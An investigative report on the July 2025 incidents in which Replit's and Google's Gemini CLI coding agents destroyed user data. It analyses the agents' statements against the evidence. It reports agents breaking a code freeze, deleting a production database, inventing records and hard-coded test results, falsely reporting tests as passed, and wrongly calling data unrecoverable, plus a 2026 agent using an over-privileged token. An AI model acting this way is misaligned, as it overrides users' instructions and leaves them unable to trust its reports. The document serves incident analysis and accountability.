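# What the Replit and Gemini CLI coding agents told their users after destructive failures in July 2025

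## The two incidents and the evidence that survives

In July 2025, two AI coding agents lost or deleted their users' data, then gave those users accounts of the damage that were wholly or partly wrong. One agent came from Replit, which sells a platform for building software. Its user was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people starting business-software companies. The other agent was Gemini CLI, a Google command-line tool, and its user was Anuraag Gupta, a product manager. Both men were trying "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and leaving the software to write it.

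Data loss has long been common in computing, and neither loss was large. The incidents became famous because of the agents' messages, which included assurances that proved wrong and then long, abject apologies. Press reports called some of these messages lies and others confessions. Whether either word fits depends partly on what information a coding agent has when it describes its own work, which depends on how it is built.

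### How a coding agent learns what its commands did

A coding agent is a language model that writes code and runs commands for a user in a repeated cycle of acting and receiving the result. Simon Willison's *Gemini CLI* uses the term "terminal agent" for the kind that runs in the command line, where it can read and write files and execute commands. Addy Osmani's *Gemini CLI Tips and Tricks* describes Gemini CLI as choosing among tools and carrying out multi-step plans.

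The model only produces text and cannot access a disk or a database directly. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs its commands and returns the results to it.

Suppose a user asks for a new folder called "reports". The harness sends the model that request, along with standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that specifies one operation, in this case the command `mkdir reports`. The harness runs the command and collects its printed output and usually an exit code, which is zero if the command succeeded and nonzero if it failed. It adds these to the text of the session and sends that text to the model again. The model then produces either another tool call or a message to the user.

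The model's context window is the text it takes as input when it writes its next output. It includes the user's messages, command results and the model's own statements from earlier turns, so a mistaken statement at one turn becomes part of the input for the next.

A person who drags a folder across a screen sees it land, but the model learns what happened only from a few lines of text returned by the harness. If the harness drops or shortens those lines, the model bases its next output on what remains. The website frontpage has a copy of a discussion of Gupta's case on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. In it, a commenter with the handle gpm described using tools that left the model unaware that a terminal command had failed, tools that cut a command's output until it was useless, and an editor that omitted a file it was supposed to send. Another commenter described watching an agent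 miss the output of its own passing tests and rewrite working code several times. These are anecdotes from pseudonymous users about other products, so they establish only that such faults occur.

In many command lines, a command that creates a folder prints nothing when it works, so an empty result may mean either that it succeeded or that an error message was lost on the way back. A read-after-write check resolves this by looking at the system after a change to confirm that the change took place. For a new folder, that takes one more tool call to list the directory. A harness can force such a check, or the model can request one, but the basic loop doesn't guarantee it.

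### Replit

On 12 July 2025, Lemkin blogged that he had built a prototype with Replit in a few hours. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), compiled from his posts and screenshots, is the fullest dated account of what followed. By 17 July he had run up $607.70 in charges in three and a half days, on top of a $25 monthly plan, and was calling Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood.

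He was building a web app around a database of business contacts. Replit hosted both the app and the database, according to a press article that a University of Alicante blog reposted under the title *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The Stack reported that the underlying models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Lemkin then complained in his posts that the agent had spent a whole day hiding bugs with invented data and reports, and had misreported a unit test, a small automatic check on one piece of code. He had also ordered a code freeze, an instruction that nothing in the project may change for a time, and the agent kept breaking it. On 20 July he wrote that apps like Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, so his was presumably just a sentence in the agent's context window. Fortune's description of a system in a designated "code and action freeze" makes it sound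 more like a setting that somebody had switched on.

On 18 July Lemkin posted that Replit had deleted the entire production database, the one a live application and its users depend on, during the freeze. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reports that it held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, which is consistent with Fortune's rounder numbers. When questioned, the agent produced messages full of self-blame, and it also told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. On 19 July he reported that a rollback, which returns the project to an earlier state, had worked. He kept using the product, with less enthusiasm, and by the end of 20 July had concluded that it was not ready for the non-programmers Replit was aiming it at. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion in a post on X, which Fortune quoted on 23 July.

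The timeline is less certain than the retellings suggest. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the incident to 18 July on its *SaaStr* page, but that is the day Lemkin made the deletion public. His post headed "Vibe Coding Day 9", reproduced by Geeks Around Globe, puts the deletion at the end of "yesterday", which would be 17 July, when The Register reports he was still cheerful. In another post he wondered whether the deletion had happened between two of his sessions. His count of days is also off, because The Register dates Day 7 to 17 July, which would make 18 July Day 8 rather than Day 9.

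The order of events matters more than the exact day. In The Register's account, Lemkin was complaining about fake data before the database disappeared. SFist (2025) put the fabrication after the deletion, as an attempt to cover it up. The Register's order is preferable because Lemkin's complaint, as The Register quotes it, was about bugs and a unit test.

Accounts of the recovery differ too. Fortune wrote that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while the article on the Alicante blog credits Replit. In his 19 July post, the earliest of these accounts, Lemkin wrote simply that the rollback worked.

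### Gemini CLI

Google had released Gemini CLI only in June 2025, after Anthropic's Claude Code in February and OpenAI's Codex CLI in April. Gupta was comparing it with Claude Code on a Windows computer, in a folder he had set aside for experiments. The AI Incident Database entry for his case, *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, gives the date as 21 July.

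Commenters in the Hacker News thread quote his request, which asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in to "AI CLI experiments" and to move all the existing files in that folder to "anuraag_xyz project". The agent replied that it could not rename the folder it was in and proposed another approach. It issued a command to create the new folder, then commands to move the files there, and reported that it had moved them.

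LatestLY reports that Gupta searched the desktop for the files, used the file manager and double-checked the path, but found no such folder. The original folder was empty. He asked the agent to put everything back, and it tried several times to retrieve files from a folder that did not exist. It finally wrote a message that began "I have failed you completely and catastrophically" and said the data was lost. The blog techyteacher0 (2025), which reposted a report by the news site Mashable, has a fuller text of that message.

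Gupta filed a bug report with Google and published a write-up, which WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) dates to 25 July. In the write-up, he concluded that each file had overwritten the one before it, leaving only one. Several readers dispute that explanation.

Some accounts simplify the request. Mashable's, as techyteacher0 reposted it, mentions moving the files to a new folder but omits the renaming, and WinBuzzer describes a move into a new sub-directory. The exact destination matters for working out where the files went. In the move command that commenters quote, it begins with two dots, which mean one level up in a Windows path, so the agent was trying to move the files to a folder beside the original.

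### What evidence exists

Nearly all the evidence about the Replit incident comes from Lemkin, who posted on X throughout, blogged, recorded a video for LinkedIn and spoke to Fortune. His screenshots are the only source for most of the agent's words, and The Register said only that they "appear to be" Replit messages. They also show only part of the exchange. The Stack noted that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so it is often unclear what question a given message answered. Neither he nor Replit is known to have published an execution log, which would show the commands the agent ran and their results. Replit hosted both the agent and the database, so if anyone kept such a log, Replit would most likely have it.

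Masad's post is the only evidence from Replit's side, and it is credible because it went against his company's interest. He wrote that the agent, working in development, had deleted data from the production database. This establishes that the deletion happened, but it does not authenticate any particular screenshot or explain why the agent ran the command. The Stack thought "production" was a grand word for a hobby project only days old. That is a fair point about the stakes, though Masad used the word himself.

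The Gemini CLI incident has less press coverage than the Replit one, but its primary record may be much better. The AI Incident Database cites issue 4586 in the tool's public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. It also cites a text file attached to the issue, which it describes as a purported record of the "full powershell conversation" (PowerShell is a Windows command line). A whole session is much more useful than a few screenshots because it keeps the order of events and the user's own words. However, a terminal record preserves only what appeared on Gupta's screen, and gpm's examples suggest that this may differ from what the harness passed to the model.

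The write-up is weaker evidence than the session record, particularly on causes. Gupta wrote in it that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command line works and had produced the technical analysis with the help of AI, and he invited experts to correct him. WinBuzzer nevertheless took its explanation of the loss from that analysis. The write-up is almost certainly his, because the Hacker News thread, the site that hosts the write-up and the GitHub account that Slashdot attributes to him all carry the same username. According to Slashdot's summary of Mashable's report, Google did not respond to Mashable before publication, so the Gemini CLI case has no admission comparable to Masad's.

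Accounts further from the events quickly become less reliable. *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is labelled "AI generated". It conflates the loss of Gupta's files with a separate security problem that let attackers extract data unnoticed, and reports that Google issued urgent patches in response to both. A reader who first learned of the case there would believe that Google had fixed the fault that lost Gupta's files.

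### Two tests for a statement

The word "lie" covers several questions that are easier to answer separately. One is whether the agent's statement was true. Another is whether the agent had adequate evidence for it. A statement made without adequate evidence is unsupported, even if it turns out to be true, like a lucky guess.

When a statement was wrong, it also matters where the evidence against it was. The evidence was in context if it was already in the agent's context window, checkable if the agent could have obtained it with a tool call or from documentation it could open, and out of reach if the agent had no way to obtain it.

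An invented case shows how these grades work. A user asks an agent to copy a folder of photographs to a backup drive, and the agent reports that the backup is complete, but the drive is empty. If the copy command returned a line reading "disk full", the evidence was in context and the agent's report contradicted it. If the command printed nothing, listing the drive's contents would have exposed the failure, so the evidence was checkable. In another version, the agent can only put the photographs in a shared folder, and a program on another machine sends them to the drive. That program has crashed, and no command available to the agent would have revealed the crash, so the evidence was out of reach.

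The report was false in all three versions. It was also unsupported in the last one, because the agent had no information about the last step of the transfer and could have said only that the photographs were in the shared folder. Suppose instead that the copy command had printed nothing because it had failed, but the user's sister had copied the photographs by hand that morning. The report would then have been true, but the agent would have had no better grounds for it.

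Sorting real statements this way takes different kinds of record. We can often tell whether a statement was true by checking whether the data came back. Documentation can show that a fact was checkable. Showing that the evidence was in the model's context requires a record of the text the harness had returned to the model before it wrote the statement, but Lemkin's screenshots mostly show the agent's messages.

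## The Replit agent's claim that the data could not be restored

The Replit agent's statement to Lemkin that the data was gone for good is the easiest of its claims to test, because the data was later recovered.

Lemkin wrote on X that the agent had assured him that Replit's built-in rollback did not support database rollbacks, that recovery was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed all database versions. He added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." The Register dates this post to 19 July, but the copy in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) is dated 18 July, probably because of time zones.

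This is Lemkin's paraphrase, which The Register and LatestLY repeat without quoting the agent's own message. Later versions differ. In Fortune's milder version, the agent told him that a rollback would not work in this scenario, while in a stronger version on the SaaStr website, it at first denied that any rollback feature existed. An agent could say that rollback does not cover databases while acknowledging that the feature exists. Lemkin's post is the better guide to what the agent said because he wrote it soon after the exchange, while the SaaStr article came after Replit had announced its fixes.

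### Judging each part

The claim that rollback did not cover databases was about the product in general, and it was false. The Stack quoted Replit's quick-start documentation, which described a rollback as discarding everything done since a checkpoint, including "any database changes". Soto (2025) had explained the mechanism in *Replit App History* two months before the incident, writing for Neon, the company that supplied Replit's databases. Each checkpoint recorded the state of the database along with the code. Neon also kept a history of changes to the data, typically for up to seven days, and Replit could rewind the database to any moment in that window. Soto gave dropped tables and bad migrations (changes to a database's structure) as examples of damage the feature could reverse. Her article promotes a product, so its description of "instant, accurate rollback" should be treated with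 some caution, but she wrote it before anyone had a reason to defend Replit over Lemkin's database.

The agent's claim that the data could not be restored was false, according to Lemkin's own evidence. He is a good witness on this point because he was furious with Replit and had no motive to give its rollback feature undeserved credit.

The agent's claim that it had destroyed all database versions was false, because one version survived for Lemkin to restore, and it probably hadn't destroyed any saved version. According to LatestLY, a screenshot shows the agent confirming that it had run `npm run db:push` without asking. This command runs a script from the project's own files, and a script named `db:push` conventionally changes the tables in a live database to match the definitions in the code. Such a script can drop a table and everything in it, but it acts on the database's current contents.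 The history that Soto described was in Neon's storage, and nothing in her account suggests that a command of this kind could erase it.

The agent's reasons are also hard to reconcile. If Replit's rollback had never covered databases, destroying database versions would not have affected whether it could restore the data. Lemkin may have combined the agent's answers to several different questions, so this inconsistency is only weak evidence about how the agent arrived at its reasons.

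### How the data came back

Press accounts disagree over whether Lemkin or Replit recovered the data. Fortune reported that the data was recovered "manually". Gil reported in the Gizmodo article *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that Lemkin had retrieved it himself. Masad wrote that Replit had backups and described "a one-click restore for your entire project state".

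These accounts seem compatible. By "manually", Fortune most likely meant that Lemkin restored the data himself, without the agent, which is also how Gil put it. Lemkin's post mentions only a rollback that worked, not anyone copying records back by hand. Vanlightly, in a blog post about cleaning up after AI failures, also wrote that Lemkin went against the agent's advice, performed the rollback and got his data back. The Fast Company article that *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes credits Replit, which is consistent with this if "Replit" means the product and not its staff.

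Masad was describing what the feature does for any user, not what Lemkin did, so his sentence is weaker evidence than it seems. LatestLY also reports that Masad contacted Lemkin on the Friday morning to offer help. That Friday was 18 July, the date on LatestLY's copy of Lemkin's post about the rollback. Replit's staff may therefore have pointed Lemkin to the feature or operated it for him.

Lemkin probably used the checkpoint rollback, with or without a hint from Replit. Nobody has published which checkpoint he chose or a comparison of the records before and after, so it isn't known whether every record returned. The agent's claim was still wrong, because the data was recoverable in every account of what happened.

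### Two meanings of "rollback"

A database engine, the software that stores data and carries out commands on it, groups changes into transactions. While a transaction is open, the command `ROLLBACK` discards its changes. The command `COMMIT` makes them permanent, after which `ROLLBACK` can't undo them. By default PostgreSQL, the engine behind Neon's service, commits each statement as soon as it succeeds, so by the time a user notices a mistaken deletion, `ROLLBACK` usually can't undo it.

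Replit used the same word for returning a whole project to a checkpoint. In that operation, according to Soto, Neon creates a branch, a version of the database as it stood at the chosen moment, and Replit then replaces the current database with that branch. This doesn't reverse the deletion inside the database engine.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a project has one table of contacts.

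| Time | What happens | Contacts in the live table |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Replit saves a checkpoint | Adams, Baker, Chen |
| 10:03 | A customer adds a contact | Adams, Baker, Chen, Diaz |
| 10:05 | A command deletes every row, and the engine commits the deletion | none |
| 10:06 | The user issues `ROLLBACK` in the database | none |
| 10:10 | The user returns the project to the 10:00 checkpoint | Adams, Baker, Chen |

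At 10:06 the transaction rollback does nothing because the database has already committed the deletion. At 10:10 the checkpoint rollback restores the three rows Replit saved before the deletion, but not Diaz's, which was added after the checkpoint. If the platform can also restore the database to any moment, as Soto wrote that Replit's could, the user could choose 10:04 and recover all four rows. If the deletion had still been in an open transaction at 10:06, `ROLLBACK` would also have restored all four.

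Suppose the user asks an agent at 10:07 whether the deletion can be rolled back, and the agent replies, "No, a committed deletion cannot be rolled back." This is true of PostgreSQL but false of the project. The user wants the contacts back and has probably never heard of a commit, so they will take the answer to be about the project.

Measurements support the correct half of that answer. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) tested what database engines can undo on their own. All three are on the team behind LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool, and the project funded their work. They scripted 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting rows without a filter, and ran them on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite with no AI model involved. Without a backup, 17 of the 21 mistakes that apply to PostgreSQL permanently destroyed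 protected rows. Of the other four, two changed only access rights, and two took place inside a transaction that the script rolled back instead of committing.

Whether a rollback can undo a destructive command in an open transaction depends on the database engine and the command. PostgreSQL and SQLite can roll back a `DROP TABLE` inside a transaction. MySQL and MariaDB commit automatically before they drop a table, so a later `ROLLBACK` cannot restore it. All four can roll back an uncommitted `DELETE`.

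When Kaya and colleagues repeated the mistakes after setting up the minimum backup that each vendor documents, they recovered every protected row on all four engines. They had made the backup just after loading the data and wrote nothing legitimate afterwards, so the result shows that the vendors' instructions work, but not how much data a busy live database would recover. Still, as in the contacts example, the engine alone couldn't reverse the damage, but a copy from before the mistake could.

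Some database engines keep such a copy by default. In a separate experiment, Kaya and colleagues gave small AI models ordinary administrative tasks that contained hazards. On Apache Cassandra with default settings, the agents destroyed protected rows in 62 of 432 trials. Cassandra saves a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, and the researchers recovered the rows in all 62 cases. The test conditions were favourable, because the researchers added the recovery step after seeing their first results and ran it within seconds of each mistake. Still, a general statement that databases cannot undo a committed drop would be wrong for Cassandra.

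The Replit agent may have answered a question about Replit with a correct statement about PostgreSQL. PostgreSQL cannot undo a committed change to its tables, such as one made by a schema push, which would explain the phrase "did not support database rollbacks". This is uncertain because the record includes neither the agent's exact words nor Lemkin's question. It also does not explain the claim about destroying all database versions, which has nothing to do with transactions.

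The agent's information may also have been out of date. Soto wrote that Replit already let users roll back code, and presented the snapshots of data as new in May 2025. A model could have learned from its training text that only code could be rolled back. However, in *Rollback Disabled and Suggestion to Create a New Chat*, an undated thread on Replit's user forum that is probably from early 2025, a poster who appears to work for Replit explained that rollback already combined code versions recorded in Git with versions of the database. The poster also wrote that Replit had disabled rollback for old chat sessions, because the code and the database structure often no longer matched and a restore could wipe a user's data. So for a time it was correct to say that rollback wouldn't work for some projects. Soto described the new history as covering all of a user's sessions, which suggests that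 Replit had removed this restriction by July.

### What the agent could have found out

The agent could have learned it was wrong from Replit's documentation, the list of checkpoints or the restore feature itself. The public record doesn't establish whether it had access to any of them, but it contains some indications.

The page that The Stack quoted was public, but Masad wrote that the agent lacked access to "the proper internal docs" and that Replit was rolling out a fix to force a search of its documentation. If so, the agent could not have learned from Replit's documentation that rollback covered databases. However, "force" could also mean that the agent was already able to search the documentation but wasn't required to, in which case it could have checked. The SaaStr article also reports that the agent lacked the documentation, but it probably relies on Masad rather than independent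 evidence. Masad had some interest in this explanation, since missing documentation reflects less badly on a company than an agent that makes things up. No published source establishes whether Lemkin's agent could search the open web.

Even with access to the documents, the agent might not have learned that the data could be restored. Replit (2025), in its changelog of 16 May, announced "time travel" through a project's history without mentioning databases. The quick-start passage was better, but it ended by describing the effect of a rollback on the "development environment", and a careful reader might have doubted whether that included a production database. In Lemkin's project it did, because, as SaaStr's article explains, the preview and live versions of the app shared a single database. This exposed the live data to the agent, but it also meant that an ordinary rollback covered that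 data. Replit has since given the two versions separate databases, and according to its current documentation, *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a production database needs a different kind of restore.

The agent could probably have listed the checkpoints, or at least their code. The Replit poster on the forum described checkpoints as Git commits (saved versions of a project's files) with database versions attached, and an agent that can run commands in a project can normally list its commits. The list would have shown saved states from before the deletion, but not necessarily that each included a copy of the database. It could therefore have raised doubt about the agent's claim without settling whether the data could be restored.

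Soto and Replit both describe the restore feature as something a user clicks. No source mentions a tool that would have let the agent start a restore itself, so it probably couldn't have tested its claim by trying. But the lack of such a tool would show only that the agent couldn't restore the data itself, not that restoring it was impossible.

There is a little evidence that Replit's agent had at some point had information about rollback and could mention it. The user who opened the forum thread complained that the agent "always suggests rollback" as one of its options, even while Replit had switched the feature off. That was an earlier version of the agent, though, and Replit may have changed the model or its instructions by July.

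The claim was unsupported whichever of these accounts is right. If the agent could open the documentation, it evidently either didn't check it or misread it. If it couldn't, it had no basis for saying what Replit's rollback covered. The claim about destroyed versions had even less support, because the agent would have needed to know which versions existed and what had happened to them, and it probably couldn't see Neon's history. The available evidence isn't enough to determine whether such statements were lies.

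### Why a false "impossible" does harm

An agent's false claim that data cannot be recovered is harder to discover than a false claim that a backup exists, because a user who believes recovery is impossible has no reason to attempt the restore that would expose the error.

Lemkin seems to have believed the agent for a while. Analytics India Magazine quoted him as writing "No ability to rollback" and repeated the claim as fact, reporting that there was no way to reverse the operation. Lemkin later told Fortune that if he had known then what he now knew about AI tools, he would have challenged the agent and found out that it was wrong. The SaaStr article went further, saying that the false information "nearly prevented data recovery".

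Believing the agent could also have made the loss permanent. According to Soto's figures, Neon typically kept the history for no more than seven days, so a user who spent two weeks rebuilding the data by hand could have lost the means of restoring it. The window can be much shorter in other databases, such as ClickHouse, which Kaya and colleagues also tested and which lets users restore a dropped table for 480 seconds by default.

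The Stack suggested that Lemkin's "blithe acceptance" of the agent's answer showed a failure to read the manual. He could have found the passage, but Replit was selling the product to people who don't write software, and its agent was the obvious place for them to ask. A vendor that invites its customers to work by conversation can't reasonably expect them to distrust the agent's answers in an emergency. Masad did not blame Lemkin. He called the deletion unacceptable and treated the agent's lack of documentation as something for Replit to fix.

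Two incidents from 2026, which Kaya and colleagues summarise from posts by people involved, show how hard it is for an agent to establish that data cannot be recovered. In February, a coding agent that was moving DataTalks.Club's infrastructure ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes all the cloud resources listed in a record file. The file was out of date, and the command deleted the production database on Amazon's cloud service and its automated snapshots. The data was restored a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally.

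In April, an agent at PocketOS ran into a problem with its login credentials during a routine task. It found an access token in an unrelated file, with much wider permissions than the task needed, and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume contained the production database and its backups. Railway recovered the data from its own backups and later changed its system to delay deletions.

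In both cases the agent had destroyed the database and the backups stored with it. If it had reported that all copies were lost, it would have described the customer's account accurately but still been wrong, because the provider held another copy. The Replit case was less extreme, since the surviving version was available to the customer through an ordinary feature. But an agent working inside a customer's account can't inspect the provider's private backups, so it will rarely have adequate evidence that recovery is impossible. It can report that it has found no way to restore the data, and tell the user to stop making changes and contact the provider at once.

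Kaya and colleagues also compared their agents' reports with the damage they had measured. In 149 of the 739 trials with damage (20.2%), the agent left no usable account of what it had done, mostly because it ran out of turns first. Of the 616 reports that agents did write, at least 26 missed or denied a change. The researchers treat these figures as minimums because they did not reread the reports that had passed their automatic check. They tested small models running on a laptop, not commercial products such as Replit's. The figures cover whether an agent admitted the damage, so they don't show how often agents wrongly call data unrecoverable. The researchers advise operators to ignore the agent's report when deciding what to restore, and to compare the state of the database before and after.

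## The Replit agent's invented records and test results

For several days before he lost the database, Lemkin had been complaining that the Replit agent was giving him false information. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes his best-known complaint, posted on 17 July, that the agent "was lying and being deceptive all day" and kept covering up bugs by "creating fake data, fake reports, and worse of all, lying about our unit test".

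He was describing several different problems. An invented contact in a table becomes a statement only when the app or the agent presents it as real. A report on how an app is working contains many statements, each true or false. A claim that a test passed describes a single event, and even when true, it can mislead the user about whether the program works.

### Invented people and a false status report

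The agent invented people first. In *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue*, written for a security company's blog, Rebholz (2025) reconstructed the project day by day from Lemkin's posts. By his account, the agent began adding fake people to the database on 13 July to help it resolve problems, while Lemkin was fixing the same bugs over and over. On 14 July, Lemkin found made-up data again and called it lying. Gil dates the invented people to "day four", which is also 13 July by TechTarget's count. He says the agent also overwrote real data with fake entries and built a parallel, fake algorithm that made the system appear to work. He doesn't describe the algorithm, but a fake algorithm is usually a function that returns preset numbers instead of calculating a result, such as how well two contacts match.

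The figure of 4,000 invented people comes from a remark Lemkin made on the podcast 20VC. Audience Intelligence, an anonymous retelling, quotes him as saying, "No one in this database of 4,000 people existed." The figure is uncertain because SaaStr's account of the incident gives precise counts of the deleted records but doesn't mention the invented ones, and neither Lemkin nor Replit is known to have published the table. There is less reason to doubt that the agent invented people, because Lemkin objected to this at the time, before he had any larger complaint against Replit.

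At least one of the fake reports was about system performance. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German technology news site heise, describes it as falsely stating that almost all systems were working. The agent could have checked this by using tool calls to run the parts of the app and look at the results. heise's account doesn't establish whether the agent had already received error messages from the failing parts, which would have put the evidence in its context.

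### How a report of a passing test can mislead

A unit test runs one small piece of a program on known input and compares the result with the expected answer. A test runner executes the tests and prints how many passed and failed. Developers rely on tests because the results come from running the code rather than from someone's opinion of it.

In this invented Python example, an app's function should list everyone who works at a given company, but it looks for a column named `employer` when the live table's column is named `company`.

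```python
def contacts_at(company, rows):
    return [r["name"] for r in rows if r["employer"] == company]

def test_sample_rows():
    rows = [{"name": "Adams", "employer": "Acme"},
            {"name": "Baker", "employer": "Birch"}]
    assert contacts_at("Acme", rows) == ["Adams"]

def test_preset_result():
    result = ["Adams"]
    assert result == ["Adams"]
```

Both tests pass, but the function crashes on the first real row. The tests pass because their data are hard-coded, meaning the programmer typed the values into the code instead of having the tests read them from the database.

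Hard-coded input is normal in unit tests because it gives the same result every time and keeps the test away from live data. `test_sample_rows` is a reasonable test except that its rows don't match the real table. `test_preset_result` is worthless because it never calls the function, and would still pass if somebody deleted the function. An agent that ran both and reported that all tests had passed would be telling the truth, but a user who doesn't read code would conclude that the contact list worked.

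Such a report can mislead in other ways. The agent may not have run the tests, since a model can write "all tests pass" without making a tool call. It may have altered a test to make it pass. If a test expects `["Adams"]` and the function returns an empty list, the agent can change the expected answer to an empty list, and the test will pass with the bug still in place. Or the agent may have misreported the output, saying that everything passed when the runner had printed eleven passes and one failure.

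### What the sources support

The best-supported claim is that the agent used hard-coded data. Rebholz reports that on 16 July the agent admitted making up test results, using hard-coded data in place of the actual data the test needed. The agent's own admission is weak evidence until something else confirms it. It is also ambiguous, because the agent may have run a test on hard-coded data, like `test_sample_rows`, or it may have written out results that no test had produced.

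Lemkin made another complaint about tests when he reported the deletion on 18 July. Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, quotes him as writing, "It lied again in our unit tests, claiming they passed." He said he found out when batch processing, which handles many records in one run, failed and he pressed the agent to explain.

This claim may have been false, either because the agent hadn't run the tests or because some had failed. It could also have been literally true. Unit tests that run on sample rows don't use the database, so they would still pass after a command had emptied it, while a batch job that needed the real records would fail. Lemkin's account fits either explanation, and no published test output or test code shows which is right. Nothing in the sources suggests that the agent altered a test to make it pass.

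The details are missing, but the agent could run commands in the project, as the deletion shows, and running tests takes the same kind of command. If it ran them, the harness would normally have returned the runner's output, including the number of passes and failures. If it didn't, it had no result to report. Either way, it had enough information to avoid a false claim about whether the tests had passed. The main exception would be a harness that dropped or shortened the output, which users of other coding tools have described. Even then, the agent could have run the tests again or reported that it had no result.

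The agent would have needed another step to find out whether the tests were any good. If it wrote the hard-coded values earlier in the same session, they were probably still in its context. Otherwise it could have opened the test file. It could also have tried the code on real records, because Replit then kept the preview and live versions of the app on one database. The test claims are therefore easier to judge than the agent's claim that the data was unrecoverable, which depended on Replit's documentation and on backups the agent may not have been able to see.

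In a SaaStr write-up of a podcast he recorded after the deletion, Lemkin said that Claude, the model behind the agent, tries to do something the first time you ask, begins to cheat the second time, and makes things up the third. This is one user's impression after about ten days, but it fits a project in which he kept returning to the same bugs. An agent can make a failing test pass by repairing the code or by hard-coding the answer, and a user who looks only at the result can't tell which it did.

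### Did the agent invent people to hide the deletion?

The dates of Lemkin's reports show that the agent invented about 4,000 people before it deleted the database. Many later accounts wrongly say it invented them afterward to conceal the loss. The table shows what Lemkin reported and when.

| Date in July 2025 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The agent adds invented people to the database | Rebholz, Gil |
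| 14 | Lemkin finds made-up data again | Rebholz |
| 16 | The agent admits using hard-coded data in test results | Rebholz |
| 17 | Lemkin complains of fake data, fake reports and a lie about the unit test | TechTarget, Athrappully |
| 18 | Lemkin reports the deletion and another false claim about tests | Athrappully |

Sources differ by a day on some of these dates, probably because of time zones. Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom* reports that Lemkin described the deletion on Thursday evening, 17 July in California. It also puts the complaint about fake data a day earlier, so the order of events is the same, and CPO Magazine, a trade publication, gives that order too.

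The podcast provides a separate check on the order of events. The remark about 4,000 people comes from *Windsurf x Google x Cognition* (20VC, 2025). 20VC uploaded the video at 13:59 UTC on 17 July, just before seven in the morning in California, and must have recorded it earlier. Lemkin didn't report the deletion until that evening at the earliest. He next appeared in *How Do All Providers Deal with Anthropic Dependency Risk* (20VC, 2025), published on 24 July, which lists "Did Jason Just Kill Replit?" among its topics. By then the press had already picked up the figure of 4,000. Audience Intelligence is wrong to place the podcast shortly after the deletion and to present "It lied on purpose" as Lemkin's response to the agent's confession.

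A video that Lemkin posted on LinkedIn may have added to the confusion. *Artificial Intelligence coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users, and lies* (2025), an anonymous blog post from Viral World News UK, quotes him as saying in the video that he had been vibe coding for 80 hours and that Replit "was lying to me all weekend". The video's date is uncertain, but Rebholz dates the first invented people to 12 and 13 July, the weekend before the deletion. SaaStr says Lemkin had spent more than 100 hours on the project when the agent deleted the database, so the figure of 80 also suggests he was talking about an earlier stage.

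The story that the agent filled the production database with thousands of plausible fake people to hide the loss also conflicts with what Lemkin found. By Rebholz's account, the database was empty.

The mistaken version probably came from Lemkin's posts. On 17 July he accused the agent of "covering up bugs and issues" with fake data, and on 18 July he wrote that it had deleted the database and "hid and lied about it". Because both posts describe concealment and appeared a day apart, a writer summarising them could easily connect the fake data in the first to the deletion in the second. NDTV came close to this by reporting his allegation about the deletion and, in the next sentence, his complaint that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data.

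Short summaries then mentioned the 4,000 invented people alongside the deletion. OODA Loop's *AI coding assistant lies, invents 4,000 fake users*, which summarizes a story by the news site Cybernews, lists the two in one sentence without saying that one caused the other. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs wrote that the agent had tried to hide the damage by inventing about 4,000 accounts. SFist had made a similar claim without the number. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), in a summary marked as AI-generated, also says the agent fabricated data "to cover up the error". It's unclear who first connected the two events.

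No known first-hand source says that the agent used invented people to hide the deletion. Lemkin did accuse the agent of hiding it, and SaaStr's account repeats that the agent "attempted to conceal the action". Both allege that the agent falsely claimed recovery was impossible, and Lemkin's posts also allege that it falsely claimed tests had passed. Athrappully's quotation joins several remarks with ellipses, so it isn't certain that the agent made the claim about tests after the deletion or that the claim had anything to do with hiding it.

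### When placeholder data become a false report

At least some of the invented people have an innocent explanation. A new app with an empty database shows blank pages, so developers often fill it with made-up records to see whether the layout and search work. In *Code Smell 117*, Contieri writes that developers used to fake such data routinely. He recommends real data because unrealistic data make for bad tests, but he treats fake data as a poor habit rather than dishonesty. Lemkin was building a prototype, and an agent trained on other people's code could be expected to reproduce the habit.

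Lemkin had little way of telling whether the app had found real people or the agent had invented them. He wasn't a programmer, and Rebholz reports that he spent about 80% of his time checking the app, mainly by clicking around in it to find bugs. A developer who opens the code can see that a list of contacts is made up, but Lemkin saw a page of plausible names either way.

Placeholder data become a false report when the user has reason to think they are real and nothing in the app or the agent's messages indicates otherwise. Three rows named "Test User" on a draft page mislead nobody, but the same rows with realistic names, in a table that the user believes contains his customers, amount to a claim that those customers exist. Likewise, a preset score that the app displays as a calculation amounts to a claim that the app calculated it. If the agent then tells the user that the feature works,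 it has also made the claim in words.

By this standard, the innocent explanation is plausible for the first invented people on 13 July, if the agent only added them. It doesn't cover the overwriting Gil describes, because placeholders don't replace real entries. It is also weaker from 14 July onwards. Lemkin had by then objected to made-up data, so an agent that kept inventing it without telling him was no longer following an ordinary convention.

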